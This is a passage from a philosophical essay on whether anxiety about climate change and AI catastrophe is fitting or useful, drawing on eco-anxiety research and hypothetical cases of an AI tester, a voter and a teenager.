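Anxiety doesn't always help, even when there is something to do. Kurth cites a review that found it mostly harms performance when people are being evaluated, as in exams. Against this, he quotes a psychologist who says anxiety improves performance up to a point. The psychologist traces the idea to a 1908 experiment in which animals did better on a simple task when moderately anxious. That experiment is weak evidence about anxiety, because the experimenters varied the strength of electric shocks and didn't measure how the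 animals felt.

Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, review the evidence about climate change and distinguish three kinds of anxiety. Practical anxiety includes unease about whether to have children in a warming world. Existential anxiety is a response to the enormity of the threat. Social anxiety is about what other people will think, as when an environmentalist worries about seeming preachy. Kurth and Pihkala think practical anxiety is the most promising kind because it makes people look for information and think about what to do.

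Kurth and Pihkala draw some of their evidence from politics. When news stories challenged people's views on subjects such as immigration, those who felt anxious looked for more information than those who felt angry, and did so more open-mindedly. In another study, people who doubted that humans were changing the climate worried more than people who flatly denied it, and were more willing to support environmental policies. Kurth and Pihkala see this as a sign that anxiety responds to uncertainty and leads to engagement. But the doubters may have supported the policies because they thought the problem might be real, whether or not they felt anxious.

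Kurth and Pihkala also cite a study of advertisements about the dangers of electronic waste. People who felt more anxious after seeing an advertisement said it had made them think more, and they viewed its message more favorably. A statistical model was consistent with anxiety causing the thinking, which in turn changed their attitudes. This is somewhat better evidence, but the direction of causation in such a model is largely an assumption, and people who approve of a message may not act on it.

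It is also unclear how much of this evidence is about practical anxiety. Kurth and Pihkala know of no research that measures the kinds of climate anxiety separately. Some studies don't even separate anxiety from other emotions. One counted people as anxious about climate change if they had high levels of seven feelings, including guilt and shame.

The people who are most worried often feel they can do very little. In a 2021 survey led by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman, on which Pihkala also worked, 59 percent of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Kurth and Pihkala stress that only a small portion of people have severe climate anxiety. This is consistent with the survey, because worry can disrupt concentration without being severe, and respondents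 were describing all their feelings about the climate, including sadness and anger. The figures suggest that the worry made life harder for many of them, though they don't show that it was unfitting. Those who thought their governments were failing to respond also tended to be more distressed, so some of them may have been partly distressed about being let down, as in Srinivasan's cases.

Activists describe both effects. One told researchers that she avoided meat and flying because doing otherwise felt too bad, and another said that climate anxiety lessened when they were active. Other people in the studies that Kurth and Pihkala review felt powerless and asked what one tiny person could do. The activists' experience is encouraging, but it doesn't show what anxiety does to most people, because those paralyzed by anxiety would be less likely to become activists.

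### Messages meant to frighten people

Even if fear is sometimes useful, frightening people on purpose can backfire. Kurth and Pihkala report that some climate researchers consider *fear appeals*, messages designed to frighten people, ineffective and inappropriate. Vivid pictures of disaster can leave people feeling helpless, and in some studies frightening messages about the climate made liberals more supportive of environmental measures and conservatives less supportive.

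Kurth and Pihkala think this pessimism is premature. Only a few experiments have tested fear appeals about the environment. Reviews that pool many studies, mostly about other risks, find that well-designed appeals can change how people think about risky behavior. The most promising appeals also leave people with some hope or a sense that they can do something. A frightening message about smoking can include a clinic's phone number, but there is no equally obvious step to recommend in a message about AI.

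There is much less evidence about AI. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi didn't record what people did afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a lack of sustained public action, but people may do nothing because a warning didn't frighten them, or because it frightened them and gave them nothing to do. The lack of action therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction is useless. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to show people the same warning with and without a realistic action to take, and measure their fear and whether they took the action.

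Even if frightening messages worked, campaigners could be wrong to send one that frightened people more than the danger merits.

### A researcher, a voter and a teenager

Suppose three people have read the same things about AI, and each puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent. Hana tests AI models for a living. Joel votes, but his job has nothing to do with AI. Sofia is 15. All three fear mainly for humanity rather than for themselves.

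On the Simple View, anxiety is fitting for all three. If how much anxiety is fitting depends only on the odds and the stakes, the same range is fitting for each of them too, because Hana and Sofia face the same danger despite Hana's job and Sofia's lack of influence. On the strict reading of Kurth's condition, Hana's anxiety fits much more easily than Sofia's. But Sofia will probably have to live with the outcome for longest, and it would be odd to call her anxiety a mistake, but not Hana's, just because nobody has given Sofia anything to do.

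Their fears differ much more in how useful they are. Hana's unease about a test result may lead her to run the test again before she approves a model. Even then, the fear may not be good for *her*. Suppose her extra care lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, but it raises her own chance of survival by only one in a million, which would hardly make up for years of sleeping badly. Her fear could be imprudent in Fritz's sense and still be worth having for other people's sake. His subway comparison doesn't apply here because it concerns only what is good for the anxious person.

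Like Carlsmith, though, Hana may not need fear to do her work. Good habits could lead her to repeat a doubtful test anyway, and her fear contributes less the more reliable those habits are.

Joel has a few decisions to make, such as how to vote and whether to write to his representative. Some anxiety might get him to spend a few evenings finding out what the candidates propose. Once he has decided, another month of anxiety does almost nothing to help, although the danger is as great as before. If Na'aman is right, Joel's fear may fittingly fade by then. If not, the fear still fits but is no longer useful.

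Sofia is most like the family in the waiting room, but she may have to wait for decades. Five minutes of useless anxiety does little harm, while ten years of it could spoil her youth, so she has a much stronger prudential reason than they do to think about something else. But the outcome isn't settled yet, and she is only 15. A little anxiety now might affect what she chooses to study, and in ten years she could have a job like Hana's.

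Other people could also make Sofia's fear more useful. Srinivasan and Law discuss when apt anger does harm, and Srinivasan thinks this happens most often where no organized movement directs it. The same may be true of fear. If Sofia joined a group that wrote to politicians or taught its members about AI, her anxiety might do some good and be easier to bear. But Srinivasan notes that people who urge victims to nurse their anger may be using them for a cause, and a campaign that relied on frightened teenagers would have little reason to help them feel better.

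### Telling someone to calm down

People who say "calm down" may mean that the danger is smaller than it feels, a claim they need evidence about AI to support. Or they may mean only that the frightened person would be better off less afraid, which they can't support without knowing something about that person.

Suppose Sofia's father also thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If he tells her there is nothing to fear, he is saying something he doesn't believe, and she may eventually notice. He could honestly tell her that her fear makes sense, but that feeling it all evening won't help anyone. He could add that watching a film won't make her care less, just as the drug in Fritz's example didn't make anyone care less about the patient.

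Srinivasan describes a similar but harder case, in which the parent of a young black girl has to advise her about the boys who regularly harass her at school. Srinivasan thinks "don't get angry" and "nurse your anger" each contain some truth, but neither is right on its own. Sofia's father has an easier task because he doesn't have to ask her to hide her fear from people who might punish her for it.

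The same advice would be worse in Hana's case. If her manager persuades her to relax and she stops repeating doubtful tests, she may be happier, but everyone who relies on the tests is less safe. He may also have a product to release. Before she takes his advice, she should ask whether he has given her a reason to think the model is safe or only a reason to feel better about it.

The advice is worse still when it comes from the people creating the danger. If the head of an AI company tells Joel to stop worrying because worry is bad for him, the claim may be right, but it resembles the unfaithful partner's complaint about anger. Srinivasan objects that critics of anger treat its harm as fixed, when other people could often change it. She argues that victims could be spared the choice between apt anger and safety if others ended the injustice or made anger less harmful to those who feel it.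 An AI company could likewise do better than telling Joel to calm down. It could support laws that give voters a real say over what it builds, so that his fear had some use, or it could make its systems safer, so that less fear was fitting.
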